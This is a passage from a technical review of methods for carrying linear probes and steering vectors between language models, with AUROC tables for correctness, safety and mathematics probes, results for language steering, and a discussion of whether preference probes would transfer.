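For the trivia questions with Llama and Mistral, this raised the AUROC, averaged over two tasks, from 0.480 to 0.940. AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.99 for predicting which option the model will choose, and from about 0.44 to 0.89 for predicting which option is correct.

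The table shows results from larger groups of models, six for trivia and safety and four for mathematics. "Best source" means the probe that did best on the other source models, so choosing it requires no labels from the target model.

| Task | Target's own probe, raw activations | Target's own probe, angles | Carried, average source | Carried, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
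| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Within the same model, replacing thousands of entries with a few hundred angles never lowered AUROC by more than 0.016, and raised it on mathematics. Moving the probe to another model did not lower AUROC on general-knowledge exam questions from MMLU, but lowered it a lot on TruthfulQA.

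### What carried probes may be detecting

The difference between MMLU and TruthfulQA may arise because the carried probe detects which option the model is about to choose. The probe uses the activation just before the model writes a letter, and this activation encodes the chosen letter almost perfectly. These models chose the right option 87% of the time on the two-option version of MMLU, so a probe for the chosen letter would also find the correct letter about 87% of the time.

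This would explain why the carried probes' success depended so closely on the target model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across 36 combinations of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, the least accurate model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the correct option only 55.8% of the time, and probes carried into it had an average AUROC of 0.464. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B still did well, so the model's activations contain information about the correct option.

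The same pattern appeared when Bakker and Louizos moved probes between sizes of Llama on MMLU. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.505. Testing moved probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would show whether they detect anything beyond the answer that model chose.

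The mathematics result is more relevant to judging responses. The probe uses the average activation over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. A probe carried over from another model did as well as one trained on the target model's raw activations. But the test pools solutions to different problems, so a probe could transfer well just by detecting problems that are hard for every model.

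The mathematics probe also failed completely in gpt-oss-20b, a model outside the original group, where it scored about 0.52. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the information was there in a form that the carried probe didn't detect. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, may contribute. That can't be the whole explanation, since trivia probes carried over to the same model with an AUROC of 0.944.

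Safety probes carried over unevenly as well. On Toxic-chat, a collection of real user conversations, the carried probe scored 0.876 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 in gpt-oss-20b. The score in gpt-oss-20b is low partly because that model is harder to probe, since even a probe trained on gpt-oss-20b itself scored 0.731.

AUROC understates the loss from transfer for a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. With 10% of safe responses flagged, BeaverTails probes trained on the target model caught 82.0% of unsafe responses, while those carried over from the best source model caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the share fell from 65.9% to 53.0%.

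Probes usually perform worse when both the dataset and the model change than when only the model changes. An angle-based probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.705 on another model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, an easier dataset. An ordinary probe tested on GSM8K in its original model had an AUROC of 0.630. Angles therefore seem to help with new mathematics problems for reasons unrelated to changing models.

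A probe on angles can score texts, but it provides no vector to add for steering. An angle is a nonlinear function of the activation, so the probe isn't a direction in activation space. Its success shows that two models arrange texts similarly enough for the same rule to work, but not that they share a direction for correctness.

### Stitching two sizes of one model

Carrying a direction between models from one family should be easier, because they often share training data and a tokenizer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps with offsets between small and large versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained the forward and reverse maps together and added a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

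The first test of the maps was stitching, in which the early layers of one model process a text, the map converts their activations, and the later layers of the other model finish the prediction. Stitching GPT-2 small's early layers to GPT-2 medium's later layers gave an average next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The combined model could therefore use the converted activations, but it predicted no better than the small model.

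Chen and colleagues then trained probes on Pythia's 70-million-parameter model for eight text classification tasks and transferred them to the 160-million-parameter model. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes based on a few sparse autoencoder features transferred less well, especially for classifying programming code and identifying languages, unless the researchers retrained them.

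The steering vectors make Gemma 2 respond in a European language other than English. Each vector was the mean difference between text in that language and its English translation. The table shows the percentage of responses in the intended language when the prompt didn't ask for it.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
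| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

The German vector carried over almost perfectly both ways between the models, while the Czech vector hardly carried over at all. For French, a carried vector steered better than the model's own, which steered badly.

Directions for languages that were more common in web text generally carried over better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on web pages, which would include plenty of German but very little Czech. This could be the problem described earlier, where the fitting texts don't vary enough in the relevant property. The smaller model may also represent rarer languages differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

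Vectors for following format instructions carried over less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, after special tokens that mark the speakers' turns. These tokens don't occur in ordinary web pages, so the map had never been fitted to them. To carry over a direction for the quality of chat responses, a developer should probably fit the map on chat responses that use the same template.

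### Using the vocabulary instead of texts

Researchers can also fit a map without running any text through the models. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. Models with the same tokenizer have unembeddings for the same tokens. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembeddings to another's. They then used this map to carry steering vectors from middle layers between the models.

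Researchers transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, the transferred vectors and the larger model's own vectors had similar effects on the probability of choosing an answer that showed the behaviour. Toxicity vectors also transferred between sizes of GPT-2, where subtracting them made the text less toxic.

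The success is somewhat surprising given the two transfer rules. The researchers fitted the map on unembeddings, which act like probes because their dot product with an activation gives a score, but they applied it to steering vectors. In the earlier example, where B's first entry is ten times as large, a map fitted this way would turn the steering vector (1, 1) into (0.1, 1) instead of the correct (10, 1).

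The method can still work if the two models' activations are close to rotated copies of each other, because both rules then give the same answer. Other measurements in the study suggest this is roughly true here. The cosine similarities between pairs of tokens were strongly correlated across most sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-2. They matched much less closely across sizes of Gemma 2, for which Lee, Weber and colleagues report no steering results.

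Because the method needs matching tokens, it is limited mainly to models from one family. Llama and Gemma use different tokenizers, so a developer could fit the map only on the tokens both models share.

### Drawing on several layers

Most of these methods pair one layer in each model, often at the same relative depth. But two models may do the same processing at different depths, or spread it over different numbers of layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let every layer in the target model draw on all the layers in the source model. For example, the target's layer 10 might use 20% of the source's layer 12, 50% of layer 13 and 30% of layer 14. A small network sets these percentages for each text, and a second network converts the mixture into the target's coordinates.

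They trained these maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models of similar size, using the learned mixture instead of pairing layers by depth raised one measure of how well the converted activations could be matched to the real ones from 0.727 to 0.833, but barely changed another measure, from 0.447 to 0.455. The learned maps mostly kept the layers in order, and each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Limiting each target layer to a single source layer made every matching score worse.

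Sudakov and colleagues also used the maps to transfer a hallucination probe and a steering intervention between models, and reported that this worked better than the alternatives they tested. They left the probe unchanged and converted the other model's activations into the coordinates of the probe's original model. If the map were purely linear, this would be the same as the probe rule described earlier. Their map includes a nonlinear step, so in general no single direction in the other model would give the same scores.

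### Would a quality probe carry over?

These studies transfer probes for properties such as truthfulness, sentiment, correctness, safety and hallucination, but none transfers a probe for human preferences or writing quality. Most of these properties are easier to detect than a preference between two decent replies, so a similar loss in transfer could harm a preference probe more.

Kirin's linear probe, for example, chose the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs. If it kept 65% to 79% of its separation when carried into another model, as Sadeghi and Becker's probes for truthfulness and sentiment did, it would be right in about 57.5% to 59% of pairs. This estimate assumes normally distributed scores and the same proportional loss, which nobody has checked for preferences.

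A developer may not need to carry a preference probe into the new model. If she still has the labelled pairs, she can run them through the new model and fit a new probe, because the labels describe the responses rather than the model that processes them. She can also score the new model's text with the old model and the original probe, though this means running both models. Carrying the probe over is most useful when the labelled data is private or lost, or when running a second model for every response would be too expensive.

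Some correctness labels record whether a particular model solved a problem. A new model will solve different problems, so these labels don't apply to it. Collecting new labels requires generating and checking the new model's solutions, but a probe carried over from the old model could make this unnecessary if it worked well enough.

Researchers could test whether preference probes carry over by fitting maps between the models on ordinary chat responses, then testing the carried probe on pairs of replies to the same request. They should compare it with probes fitted in the new model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled pairs. If a probe fitted on 100 pairs matches the carried probe, there is little reason to carry one over.
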